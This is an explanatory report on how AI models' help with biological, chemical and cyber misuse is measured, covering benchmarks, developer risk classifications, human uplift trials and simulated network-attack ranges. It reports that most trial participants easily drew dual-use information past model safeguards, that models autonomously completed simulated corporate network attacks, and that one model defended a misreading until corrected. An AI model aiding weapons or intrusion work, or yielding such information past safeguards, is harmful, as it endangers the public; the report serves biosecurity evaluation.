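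The comparison with humans can stop being useful even earlier. A model that scores 54% on the VCT has plenty of room to improve, but it already ranks above every expert who took the test, so a better model would get the same ranking.

SecureBio has responded with a harder test, World Class Bio, which has 96 free-text questions that require knowledge held by only a few specialists in the world. Experts score below 15% on it, according to SecureBio's Ben Mueller in *When AI outgrows our best scientists*. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68%. SecureBio also plans a successor to the VCT.

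Donoughe doubts that evaluators can keep doing this. He argues that once models outperform the most capable scientists, experts can no longer supply the correct answers. He suggests asking models to predict the results of new experiments, because the experiments then show whether the predictions were right. This would not work for judging a new theory or research direction, whose value may take years to emerge.

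On other tests, models still score well below the maximum. *LifeSciBench* covers seven kinds of scientific work, with an expert-written marking guide for each task. The best of the five models in its first comparison passed 36.1% of the 750 tasks, and 171 tasks were not passed by any model. Switching to such a test makes it possible to tell models apart again, but it also starts a new series of scores, so a score of 36% on LifeSciBench after 54% on the VCT does not mean that models have become worse.

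Tests with the same name may contain different questions. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) points out that OpenAI's report on o3 and Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro both used an early version of the VCT with a slightly different set of questions. Google gave confidence intervals but no human baseline, while OpenAI, and Anthropic in its report on Claude Opus 4, gave a human baseline but no confidence intervals, so readers could not fully compare the results from the three reports alone. When a question set changes, evaluators can run the same model on both versions to measure how much of the difference in scores comes from the questions.

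Scores also depend on the tools used and the exact version of the model. In April 2026, SecureBio recorded 53.2% on World Class Bio for a pre-release version of GPT-5.5. In a later report, it recorded 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol, about nine points above GPT-5.5, which implies a score of about 59% for the older model. The two GPT-5.5 scores may differ because of the final release, the test software or both. The gain from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol is about 9 or 15 points, depending on which GPT-5.5 score is used.

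How evaluators score refusals can reverse a ranking. GPT-5.4 scored 57.2% on the World Class Bio questions it answered, but it refused about 16% of them. Counting refusals as wrong answers lowers its score to about 48%, below that of the pre-release GPT-5.5. Ignoring refusals can overstate the ability of a model that declines the hardest questions, while counting them as wrong mixes ability with willingness to answer. SecureBio also found that GPT-5.5 sometimes announced a refusal and then gave a partly correct answer, so a simple count of refusals would miss some of its ability.

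Shortcuts in the questions can raise a model's score even if the model hasn't improved at biology. In multiple-choice tests, the correct answer is sometimes longer or more precise than the others, and a model may learn to choose answers by length or precision. Evaluators can check for this by showing the model the answers without the question. A model may also have seen the test during training. Max Fenkell of Scale AI told FedScoop that Scale keeps the DualChem data private because models adapt to widely distributed tests.

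SecureBio's public dashboard of biology scores deals with some of these problems. It covers more than three years and nine model companies, and SecureBio runs each test with identical settings, so the scores are more comparable than figures from separate company reports. However, the tests can still saturate, and identical settings may suit some models better than others.

### How developers have classified their models

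Companies have to decide from these scores which safeguards a model needs. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections against its use for biological and other weapons. Anthropic added them because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold requiring them, though it had not concluded that the model had done so. Epoch AI quotes Anthropic as calling the step "precautionary and provisional".

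In July 2025, OpenAI classified ChatGPT agent, a system that can use a web browser and other tools, as "High" in biology and chemistry. This level is for models that could give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could do this and described the decision as precautionary. Google strengthened its precautions the same year, according to Hindustan Times.

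A year later, OpenAI was still treating its new models as High. Its *GPT-5.6 August update* applies the classification to GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna. OpenAI tests the models' capabilities at maximum reasoning effort, which it describes as a way to get an upper bound. This makes the tests less likely to miss an ability, but Barnett and Thiergart's objection to upper bounds still applies.

In September 2026, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5.5 had reached the first of its chemical and biological thresholds but not the second, which concerns novel weapons.

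These classifications do not measure how fast models improve. OpenAI's label stayed at High from July 2025 to August 2026 while scores on several tests rose considerably. A company may also have to adopt stronger safeguards as a precaution when it can no longer show with existing tests that a model is below a threshold, even if nobody has shown that the model is above it. The date of such a decision is therefore a poor estimate of when a model first had the ability.

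### Whether written scores understate or overstate the danger

In the 2025 RAND paper mentioned earlier, Brent and McKelvey argue that developers' tests understate the risk. They dispute the assumption that weapons work depends heavily on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn through experience and seldom write down. They cite people without formal training who completed complex technical projects, and argue that written instructions can convey much of what a person needs. They also object that common tests don't measure how much a model can help someone who already has relevant skills. In their own assessment, three models from 2024 gave accurate guidance on a difficult virology procedure.

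Donoughe has a similar view of tacit knowledge. He writes that scientists in SecureBio's research tended to overestimate both their own abilities and how hard it is to put their knowledge into words. He considers it an open empirical question how much expertise cannot be written down.

However, a high written score may exaggerate what someone could do with the model. Chan and colleagues caution that benchmark results do not establish the ability to complete an experiment from start to finish. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who has recorded oral histories of Cold War bioweapons programmes, told Hindustan Times that a user who needs the model's help will not know when its advice is bad. A 2025 laboratory trial with 153 novices found no significant benefit from access to models.

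The strongest models also still make errors. Three SecureBio biologists spent about 22 hours in open-ended conversation with pre-release versions of GPT-5.5. In one case the model proposed experiments that closely matched an unpublished study, which is evidence of planning ability. In another it misread a scientific paper and defended the mistake until the expert pointed it out.

The two arguments are partly about different users. Written scores probably overstate how much a model would help a complete beginner, and they may understate how much it would help a trained biologist. Brent and McKelvey's evidence is strongest on the second point. They assessed written guidance, so their work does not show that a novice could have carried out the procedure.

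### Nuclear and radiological tasks

Almost none of this evidence concerns nuclear or radiological weapons. The AI Security Institute's published series covers only biology and chemistry. Anthropic has tested its models for nuclear risks with the US National Nuclear Security Administration, but it does not publish the results. Gupta and colleagues included nuclear and radiological scenarios in their large red-team exercise, but a single exercise cannot show a trend. Secrecy is understandable because the questions and answers could be sensitive, but it prevents outsiders from checking whether models have improved at these tasks as much as they have in biology.

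## What trials with human participants found in successive years

Neither RAND's exercise in 2023 nor OpenAI's study in 2024 found a statistically significant benefit from access to a language model. Several later trials of written or computer-based work did find one, and some of the gains were large. The only large laboratory trial, which used models from the middle of 2025, found no significant difference in how many people completed its main sequence of tasks. Models have therefore become more useful for written and computer-based work, but the evidence that they help in a laboratory is weak and out of date.

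### Beginners at a desk

The AI Security Institute had people without a scientific background write protocols for a virology procedure. Some used leading models and others had only the internet. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high in the group with models (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). The Institute published this result in December 2025, in a report on models released up to October 2025.

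Odds are the number of successes divided by the number of failures, so an odds ratio of 4.7 does not mean that the success rate was 4.7 times as high. If 10% of the internet-only group had written a feasible protocol, the ratio would correspond to 34% in the group with models. If 40% had, it would correspond to 76%, which is less than twice as high.

Even the lower end of the interval is a considerable improvement. By a separate calculation, a simple comparison of two equal groups would need about 260 protocols to give a 95% interval this narrow, whereas RAND's main comparison had 12 plans.

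In a study released in February 2026, Zhang and colleagues tested two groups of beginners on questions from eight sets of biology and general science tests. Ten people with backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between tasks with models and tasks with only the internet. Another 47 people, who had technical backgrounds and could program, did longer coding and agent tasks, either with models or with only the internet. Participants could consult several models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude Opus 4 became available halfway through, but only 11% of participants used it.

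Beginners with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87. *Novice Uplift?*, a critical commentary on the study, points out that accuracy rose from only 5% to 17%, so most answers were still wrong. (These rounded percentages give a ratio of about 3.4, so the published figure probably comes from a statistical model and not from simple division.)

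On three of the four test sets with an expert baseline, beginners with models outperformed experts who had only the internet. This may be partly because the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the beginners had ample time. The study also relied on very few people for the written questions, and participants knew whether they had a model. In a long virology task, both groups received the published paper that described the underlying method. This may have made the benefit of the models look smaller, because the internet-only group did not have to find the paper.

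Refusals hindered participants much less than they had hindered RAND's teams. Almost 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting dual-use information from the models despite their safeguards.

### When the model alone does better

In the study by Zhang and colleagues, people working with a model often did worse than the model alone. Beginners with models scored 28% on the Virology Capabilities Test, according to Hindustan Times. Experts averaged 22%, and the leading model of spring 2025 scored about 44% alone.

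Zhang and colleagues conclude that the participants did not get as much help from the models as they could have. A beginner may, for example, replace a correct answer with a wrong one. A beginner using a model may therefore score lower on a test than the model does alone. Uplift can also grow without a new model, as people learn to use the existing ones better.

### Trials by Anthropic and Amazon

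Anthropic runs uplift trials on its own models and reports the results in its system cards, which describe each model's tests and risks. Its trials with beginners on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 found notable uplift in written plans for acquiring biological weapons. Zhang and colleagues note that this finding contributed to the stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4. However, Anthropic reported in March 2025 that even the best plan in its trials contained mistakes that would have caused it to fail.

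Later system cards also report trials with specialists. In Anthropic's 2025 trial of Claude Opus 4.5, biologists with doctorates who used the model scored 1.97 times as high on a written virology task as those who had only the internet. The 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview describes tests with 33 such biologists, who averaged 0.64 out of 1 with a model and 0.37 with only the internet. The difference was statistically significant, but none of their plans was fully viable.

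The lower ratio in the later trial, about 1.7, does not show that the newer model helped less. The trials used different tasks, and because the comparison group scored 0.37, the ratio could not have exceeded 2.7. Anthropic also has an interest in the results of tests on its own products, so independent trials with specialists would be valuable.

Before releasing one of its models, Amazon tested it in a large red-team exercise that Gupta and colleagues published in July 2026. The participants had little relevant training. Those in the biological scenarios, for example, had passed at least one college course in a subject such as microbiology but had not completed a degree in the field.

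One group planned with only the internet on the first day and revised its plans with the model on the second. Another group never had the model, and a third had it from the start. This design separates the model's help in writing a new plan from its help in improving an existing one. Specialists scored the plans without knowing which group had written them.

By one measure, the model gave expert-level instructions in all four domains, but Gupta and colleagues confirmed material uplift (an improvement both statistically significant and large enough to matter) only in the radiological domain. Both findings can be true because expert-level instructions add little if people can find equally useful material with a search engine.

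### The laboratory trial of summer 2025

The few earlier studies of hands-on work were either very short or had no more than about ten participants. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial, which the non-profit Active Site ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Its 153 participants were mostly undergraduates and had at most two weeks of experience in the relevant laboratory methods.

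All participants first took a four-hour course in using language models. The researchers then randomly assigned 77 people to use models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet with all known AI tools blocked. Over eight weeks, from 26 June to 22 August 2025, participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They received goals and safety training but no instructions, and they worked alone. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

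The models included Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 series and OpenAI's o3. Their safety classifiers, filters that block dangerous requests, were switched off, so refusals are less likely to explain the result than they were in RAND's exercise.

Five tasks modelled parts of the work of producing a virus. The main outcome was whether participants completed three of them: growing cells, joining pieces of DNA (molecular cloning), and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with models completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 people without them (6.6%). The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). With only nine successes in total, the trial could not rule out either a large disadvantage or a more than twofold benefit from models.

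Hong and colleagues had planned the trial on the assumption that 18.8% of participants without models and 40.4% of those with them would finish, many more than did. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a survey of biosecurity experts, virologists and superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) taken before the results came out. Respondents forecast 12% and 27%, which was closer but still much too high.

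Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds (an increase from 6.6% to about 12%).

People with models did slightly better on other measures. On the cell-growing task, 68.8% of them succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without models (p = 0.059), and they finished about six days earlier. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the success rates were 79.7% and 62.5% (p = 0.025). These p-values are one-sided, which means they test only whether models helped. The usual two-sided values would be roughly twice as large, so even the second result would be borderline. The second comparison also leaves out people who dropped out, which could make the groups less comparable.

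Hong and colleagues later combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that access to a language model made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. If the statistical model's assumptions hold, there is a 95% probability that the true value lies in that range. They put the probability of any benefit at about 86%. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than a planned comparison.

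The group with models also had the higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 smaller steps that the researchers followed. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* concludes that the trial gives "some confidence there was not a large effect". This is reasonable if "large" means something like the fivefold improvement mentioned earlier as a cause for concern, but an improvement of two or two and a half times remains possible.

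### Wrong advice or missing skill

The trial's result seemed to support the view that tacit knowledge protects against misuse by beginners. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, and Hong and colleagues suggest that people learn some laboratory techniques better from a demonstration than from text. Participants who had access to models also lost confidence in them between the second and the eighth week.

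Even trained scientists do the same work differently. The New York Times (2026) describes an experienced technician who had been letting a reaction run for 120 seconds instead of 90 without realising it, which improved the experiment. A written protocol would not have contained that detail, so a language model trained on written protocols could not have passed it on.

But the tasks on which participants failed do not fit this explanation well. Growing cells depends heavily on careful handling and visual judgement, yet more than half of the internet-only group succeeded, far more than the researchers had expected. Models also seemed to help most on this task. They gave little help with molecular cloning, which begins with choosing the right pieces of DNA and a method for joining them, a step that people can do entirely on a computer.

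*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), an analysis by SecureBio and RAND, examined that choice. The original study had counted 56 people with models as choosing correctly because their requests for materials included the right pieces. Many had also requested wrong pieces, so the analysts checked the laboratory notebooks to see what each person used in the final attempt. The table shows how many people remained at each stage.

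| Stage of the cloning task | People with models |
|---|---|
| Assigned to the group | 77 |
| Requested any materials | 60 |
| Used the right pieces of DNA | 33 |
| Also used a suitable method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Of the 60 people who requested materials, 31 went into their final attempt with a faulty plan. The other 29 had a plan that could have worked; 12 of them (41%) succeeded and 17 failed. On the original count, the success rate would have been 12 of 56, or 21%.

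Rodriguez and colleagues found in the conversation logs that the models often gave incorrect advice, which may explain why so many plans were faulty. Hong and colleagues had also noticed wrong DNA sequences and materials in the models' answers. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, told Hindustan Times that the answers often "looked plausible but were wrong".

Rodriguez and colleagues present 41% as an upper limit. People who made the right choice may have been more careful or more able than the rest, so the others might have failed in the laboratory even with a correct plan. If all 60 had planned correctly and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have succeeded instead of 12, and most would still have failed.

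The analysis also covers only one of the three core tasks. SecureBio had taken a position on the wider question a week earlier, when *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026), published on its website, argued that biosecurity specialists risk relying too much on people's lack of laboratory experience. This is no reason to distrust counts taken from notebooks, but it would be useful for researchers without a stake in the argument to repeat the analysis.

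Wrong advice probably explains more of the failures in molecular cloning than lack of practical skill does. Skill still mattered, since more than half of the people with a workable plan failed. The distinction matters for forecasting because developers can correct a model's mistakes in its next version, but it is much less certain how quickly they can make a model that teaches manual skills.

### How desk and laboratory results can both be right

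Zhang and colleagues and Hong and colleagues used many of the same models, so the models' age does not explain why one study found a fourfold gain and the other found no clear gain. Chan and colleagues, who compare the two studies in their review, suggest that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work.

Simple arithmetic shows how this could happen. Suppose that a model raises the share of beginners who write a workable plan from 10% to 34%, which matches the odds ratio that the AI Security Institute found. Suppose also that one in five people with a workable plan can carry it out, with or without the model. The share who complete the whole task would then rise from 2% to about 7%. In two groups of 75, that would be about two people and five people. Chance could easily produce that difference, so a laboratory trial of this size would probably find no significant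 effect even though the model had more than tripled the success rate.

A desk study also ends when the participant hands in an answer. A grader may give partial credit or pass a plan with a small gap, while the laboratory trial required finished products that met fixed standards. Some mistakes in a plan appear only when an experiment fails, and trying again takes days.

Mistakes can also be easier to correct in a laboratory than in a written test. Participants in Active Site's trial had unlimited attempts, and a failed experiment could show them that the advice they had followed was wrong. Participants in a desk study usually get no such warning when they submit a wrong answer.

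Neither kind of study tests every step needed to cause harm. Active Site provided the laboratory and materials, and participants did the tasks separately rather than as one project. Completing them all would therefore not have shown that someone could do the same work from start to finish without outside help. But the beginners were forbidden to study outside the sessions and had only eight weeks, whereas a determined person could take longer.

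### What the delay changes

Active Site's trial ended on 22 August 2025, and the paper is dated 18 February 2026, 180 days later. By then, Claude Opus 4 had been out for about nine months. The analysis of the transcripts followed in November 2026, more than 14 months after the last session.

Most of this delay is hard to avoid. Four people worked on the trial for more than a year, according to a first-hand account written for METR (2026), an organisation that measures the capabilities of AI systems. They had to design and pilot the tasks, get ethical approval and recruit the participants. Companies often have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Four new leading models came out during the trial, and the participants could use two of them only in its last weeks.

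The result's age matters most for the estimate of how much models help. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and they handle badly worded questions much better. Both improvements should help beginners especially. The upper limit of 2.62 therefore applies to the models of mid-2025 and is weak evidence about those of late 2026. But checking a new model's advice does not show whether people would have followed it, or what would have gone wrong next, so the size of any increase in how much models help is unknown.

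Other findings from the trial remain useful. About 7% of beginners completed the core tasks in eight weeks with only the internet, and this figure does not depend on any model's ability. Experts had disagreed widely about this baseline before the trial. Researchers can now use it to decide how many participants to recruit and to judge whether an increase of, say, 15 percentage points is important. The trial's evidence that a high benchmark score does not guarantee success in the laboratory still holds, though the gap between scores and laboratory performance may be smaller for newer models.

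The METR article proposes large trials about every six months, with quicker benchmark tests for each model in between. The trial cost $1.9 million, compared with estimates of $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, and testing another model adds little to the cost once the participants are in place. Finding people who can run such trials is harder than paying for them, according to the article.

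Active Site's results appeared almost eight months after the first session. Even if new trials started every six months, the same delay would mean that the latest available result described models participants had begun using 8 to 14 months earlier. The article accepts a delay only where a company can still tighten a model's safeguards after release, which it cannot do with an open-weight model because anyone can download and keep a copy.

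### Trials with models from 2026

By the end of November 2026, no one appears to have published a completed laboratory trial with models from that year. Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview show that a 2026 model can help specialists with written work, but the tests did not include laboratory work.

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes another desk trial, which compared Beam, the US company's first open-weight model, with Kimi K3, another open-weight model. The trial had 20 participants and found no significant difference, but with so few people, only a very large difference would have been significant. The comparison can also show only whether Beam adds to the help already available from Kimi K3, which could itself be considerable. Reflection's own laboratory trials are at an early stage.

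A pilot study outside biology suggests a more direct way to measure change between models. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 or its newer Claude Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours to make the same piece of machine-learning software run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

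Biologists could use the design of METR's pilot with a harmless laboratory task and add a newer model each time they repeat it. They would also need a group without any model, because the pilot measures only how much more the newer model helps than the older one.

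## Cyber planning tasks and the record of capability forecasts

A laboratory trial like Active Site's takes too long to repeat for every new model, and one or two results are too few to show a trend. Cyber tasks run entirely on computers, and a program can check the outcome, so evaluators can give each new model the same set. The tasks also test more than planning, because a model can carry out the steps it has worked out in the same simulated network. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked cyber abilities since 2023. Between November 2025 and May 2026, new results twice showed these abilities improving faster than AISI had estimated.

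### How evaluators measure a time horizon

A model's *time horizon* is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Evaluators give the model several attempts at each task, using tasks of very different lengths, and compare its success rate with task length. AISI adopted this method from METR. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the Institute timed experts on more than a third of its tasks and used expert estimates for the rest.

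Success usually becomes less likely as tasks get longer. AISI describes this decline with a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that stays between 0 and 100%. A simple version is:

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

Here p is the probability of success, t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the 50% time horizon, and k is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. A hypothetical model with h = 60 minutes and k = 1 would solve half of the one-hour tasks, 80% of the 15-minute tasks and 20% of the four-hour tasks. Its 50% horizon is an hour but its 80% horizon is only 15 minutes, so a time horizon means little without its success rate. If k were 2, the 80% horizon would be 30 minutes.

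AISI estimated that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes when it could use up to 2.5 million tokens per task. The 16 minutes is how long human experts need for tasks that the model is estimated to complete 80% of the time, not how long the model worked. It also doesn't mean that the model could replace an expert for 16 minutes, because models fail at some tasks that people do quickly, and they easily complete others that people find hard.

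To estimate a trend, evaluators plot the horizons of the best models against time and fit an exponential curve:

H = H₀ × 2^(m / D)

H₀ is the horizon at the start, m is the number of months since then, and D is the *doubling time*, the number of months in which the horizon doubles. With a doubling time of eight months, the horizon grows 2.8-fold in a year.

### Two estimates overtaken in six months

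The AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that the 50% horizon on its cyber tasks grew from less than ten minutes in early 2023 to more than an hour by mid-2025. AISI called the resulting doubling time of roughly eight months an upper bound, so progress may have been faster.

By February 2026, AISI's internal estimate of the doubling time was 4.7 months. It covered the period since late 2024, when the first reasoning models (which work through a problem step by step before answering) appeared. In May, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had substantially exceeded both trends. AISI could not tell whether these results were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend, and it did not give a third doubling time.

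Part of the change between November and February may come from the choice of starting date. In a separate study, the safety research firm Lyptus Research tested models with the help of ten security professionals and found a doubling time of 9.8 months when measured from 2019 but 5.7 months when measured from 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The table compares these estimates with AISI's reading of METR's data on software tasks. The last column was calculated separately, using the doubling times.

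| Estimate | Period | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute, cyber, November 2025 | Early 2023 to mid-2025 | about 8 months | 2.8-fold |
| AISI, cyber, February 2026 | Since late 2024 | 4.7 months | 5.9-fold |
| Lyptus Research, cyber | Since 2019 | 9.8 months | 2.3-fold |
| Lyptus Research, cyber | Since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3-fold |
| AISI, from METR's software tasks | Since late 2024 | 4.2 months | 7.2-fold |

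All the estimates for the recent period give shorter doubling times than those that reach further back. Progress evidently sped up, so no single doubling time describes the whole record. The measurements also changed. AISI's first estimate relied on specialists' guesses about how long the tasks would take, while the later work included timed attempts by experts.

Forecasts based on doubling times of eight and 4.7 months diverge quickly. Starting from a one-hour horizon, the slower trend reaches eight hours after two years and the faster one about 34 hours. AISI tested how much its February estimate depended on individual models by leaving out one at a time. The doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so no single model had produced the trend. The next two models, which appeared within three months, still departed from it.

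The tests also became less informative just as progress accelerated. AISI's longest cyber task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five every time. If a model almost never fails, the logistic curve cannot show the task length at which its success rate would start to fall. True horizons of 15 and 100 hours could produce nearly the same results.

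Even a well-measured horizon depends on the test conditions. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the trend for models from the past year was about 60% steeper with a limit of 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million. A horizon is also an average over many tasks, so a longer one does not guarantee improvement on any particular task. Newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the test set.

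### Simulated attacks on whole networks

Short cyber tasks test one skill at a time, so AISI also uses cyber ranges, simulated computer networks in which a model has to complete a long sequence of steps. One of them, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The average is useful because it shows progress before any model completes the range. Mythos Preview failed to complete a second range, "Cooling Tower", but it got stuck on ordinary office systems before reaching the industrial equipment that the range was meant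 to test.

In May, AISI tested a newer version of the same model, which completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10. AISI concludes that a newer version of an existing model can noticeably change AISI's estimate of what the best models can do.

With only ten attempts per version, the rise from three successes to six does not show that ability doubled within a month. By a separate calculation, 3 successes in 10 are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, and 6 in 10 with a rate from about 26% to 88%. Chance alone could produce a difference this large between two equally capable versions (p = 0.37). The first completion of "Cooling Tower" also points to an improvement, as does AISI's statement that the newer version had stronger cyber results overall.

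Both networks were small, with weak security and no active defenders, and the model started with access to them. AISI spent five months building a harder range, "Zero Energy", with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. On 1 December 2026, AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

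This difference is much too large to be due to chance. Twelve successes in 12 runs make a true success rate below about 74% unlikely. But the range makes the improvement look more sudden than it was, because a model gets credit only if it reaches the end. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests models' cyber abilities, reports large but partial gains over GPT-5.6 Sol on challenges of graded difficulty. The success rate rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any in the most difficult category.

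A test can still distinguish between models that always pass if evaluators record how much time and money each one needs. GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra both had a perfect score on "Zero Energy", but the median run took GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra needed 15.4 hours and $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

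AISI describes the result as a floor, because more computing time, a better scaffold or human guidance could improve it. That fairly describes the models' ability on this range, but not their success against real defenders, because some test conditions made the attack easier than it would be against a real company. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a configuration error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre said that the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

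### What evaluators and experts predicted

AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the "Zero Energy" range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, but it was solved the first time AISI used it. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*, a Romanian news report, adds that cyber abilities advanced faster in 2026 than AISI forecast, even though AISI kept raising its forecasts. Few forecasters probably had better data, since AISI often tests models before their release.

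AISI now sees no evidence that the acceleration will slow down, as quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). That reasonably describes the record so far, but it does not give a rate for the coming year. In May, AISI had cautioned that its trend was neither a prediction nor a fixed law.

Forecasts about biology have missed by more. For *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters about thirteen possible AI capabilities. Most of the experts had a doctorate, and more than half had experience in both biosecurity and laboratory work. Most participants expected that a model would not match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test until after 2030.

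FRI and SecureBio then compared the teams with OpenAI's o3 and found that it had matched the best team by April 2025, within months of the survey. The typical forecast was therefore at least five years too late. o3 also outscored 94% of individual virologists on questions in their own specialities, according to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, a summary of the test's results. FRI thinks models had probably also met a second of the thirteen conditions, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats.

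Much of this error probably came from underestimating what models could already do. Models improve quickly, but o3 appeared so soon after the survey that the best models were probably already close to the virologists' level when the participants answered. Up-to-date test scores might have helped the participants more than any refinement of the forecasting method.

The mistake matters because the participants had expected the capability to raise the risk of an epidemic. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if a model matched the best virology team. The risk is not necessarily 1.5% now, because the experts gave that figure while imagining a capability that most of them considered years away. Since it arrived early, some may conclude that the danger is closer than they thought, and others that the test is a weaker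 sign of danger than they had assumed. FRI would have to ask them again to learn how they now estimate the risk.

Respondents to FRI's later survey on Active Site's laboratory trial, by Parry and colleagues, made the opposite error. They expected far more beginners with language models to succeed than the 5% who did. Virologists were furthest off, with a median forecast of 40%, and superforecasters were closest, at 16%. The groups were small and the differences between them were not statistically significant, so the survey is only weak evidence that forecasting skill matters more than knowledge of virology.

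The experts in the two surveys underestimated how well models would answer difficult questions and overestimated how much those answers would help a beginner at the bench. No simple correction would fix both errors. Moving every forecast to an earlier date would have improved the forecast for the virology test but worsened the one for the laboratory trial.

Before learning the results of the trial, the respondents expected 27% of beginners using language models from mid-2025 to succeed. Afterward, they predicted that 7% would succeed in a repeat with 2026 models and 11% in a repeat in 2030. One small trial thus lowered their expectations sharply, despite its wide margin of error. Parry and colleagues wonder whether progress will outpace these forecasts, as it has on benchmarks.

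Given this record, forecasts cannot replace tests, but they can help evaluators choose which abilities to test and, together with doubling times, how soon to retest them. A forecast is more useful when forecasters commit to it in advance, as AISI did for "Zero Energy", because a clear miss shows that the assumptions behind a testing schedule need to change.

### What carries over to biology

Some of the improvement on cyber tasks comes from abilities that biological planning also needs, such as keeping track of a long sequence of steps, using tools and recovering from errors. AISI's trends report cites METR's finding that time horizons are also lengthening in mathematics, competitive programming and the visual use of computers. Persaud and colleagues' finding that better general reasoning goes with better laboratory instructions also suggests that progress is shared across fields. A sudden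 improvement on cyber tasks is therefore a good reason to repeat biological tests early.

It does not measure biological ability, though, and none of the fields in METR's comparison involves laboratory work. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, found that the best open-weight models matched closed models released four to seven months before them, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. It warns that the gap for other capabilities cannot be inferred from these figures. The doubling time of 4.7 months likewise applies only to AISI's cyber tasks and cannot be used to predict when models will reach any biological threshold.

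The main difference between the fields is feedback. In a simulated network, a model can try a step, see at once whether it worked and try something else. AISI found that more computing time helps most when a model can check its own work in this way. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, all the models it tested stopped improving within their usual limits. A written biological plan is closer to the medical questions, since the model cannot run an experiment to find its mistakes. If software can check a biological design made on a computer, that work is more like the cyber tasks, so progress there may be faster than in written protocols.

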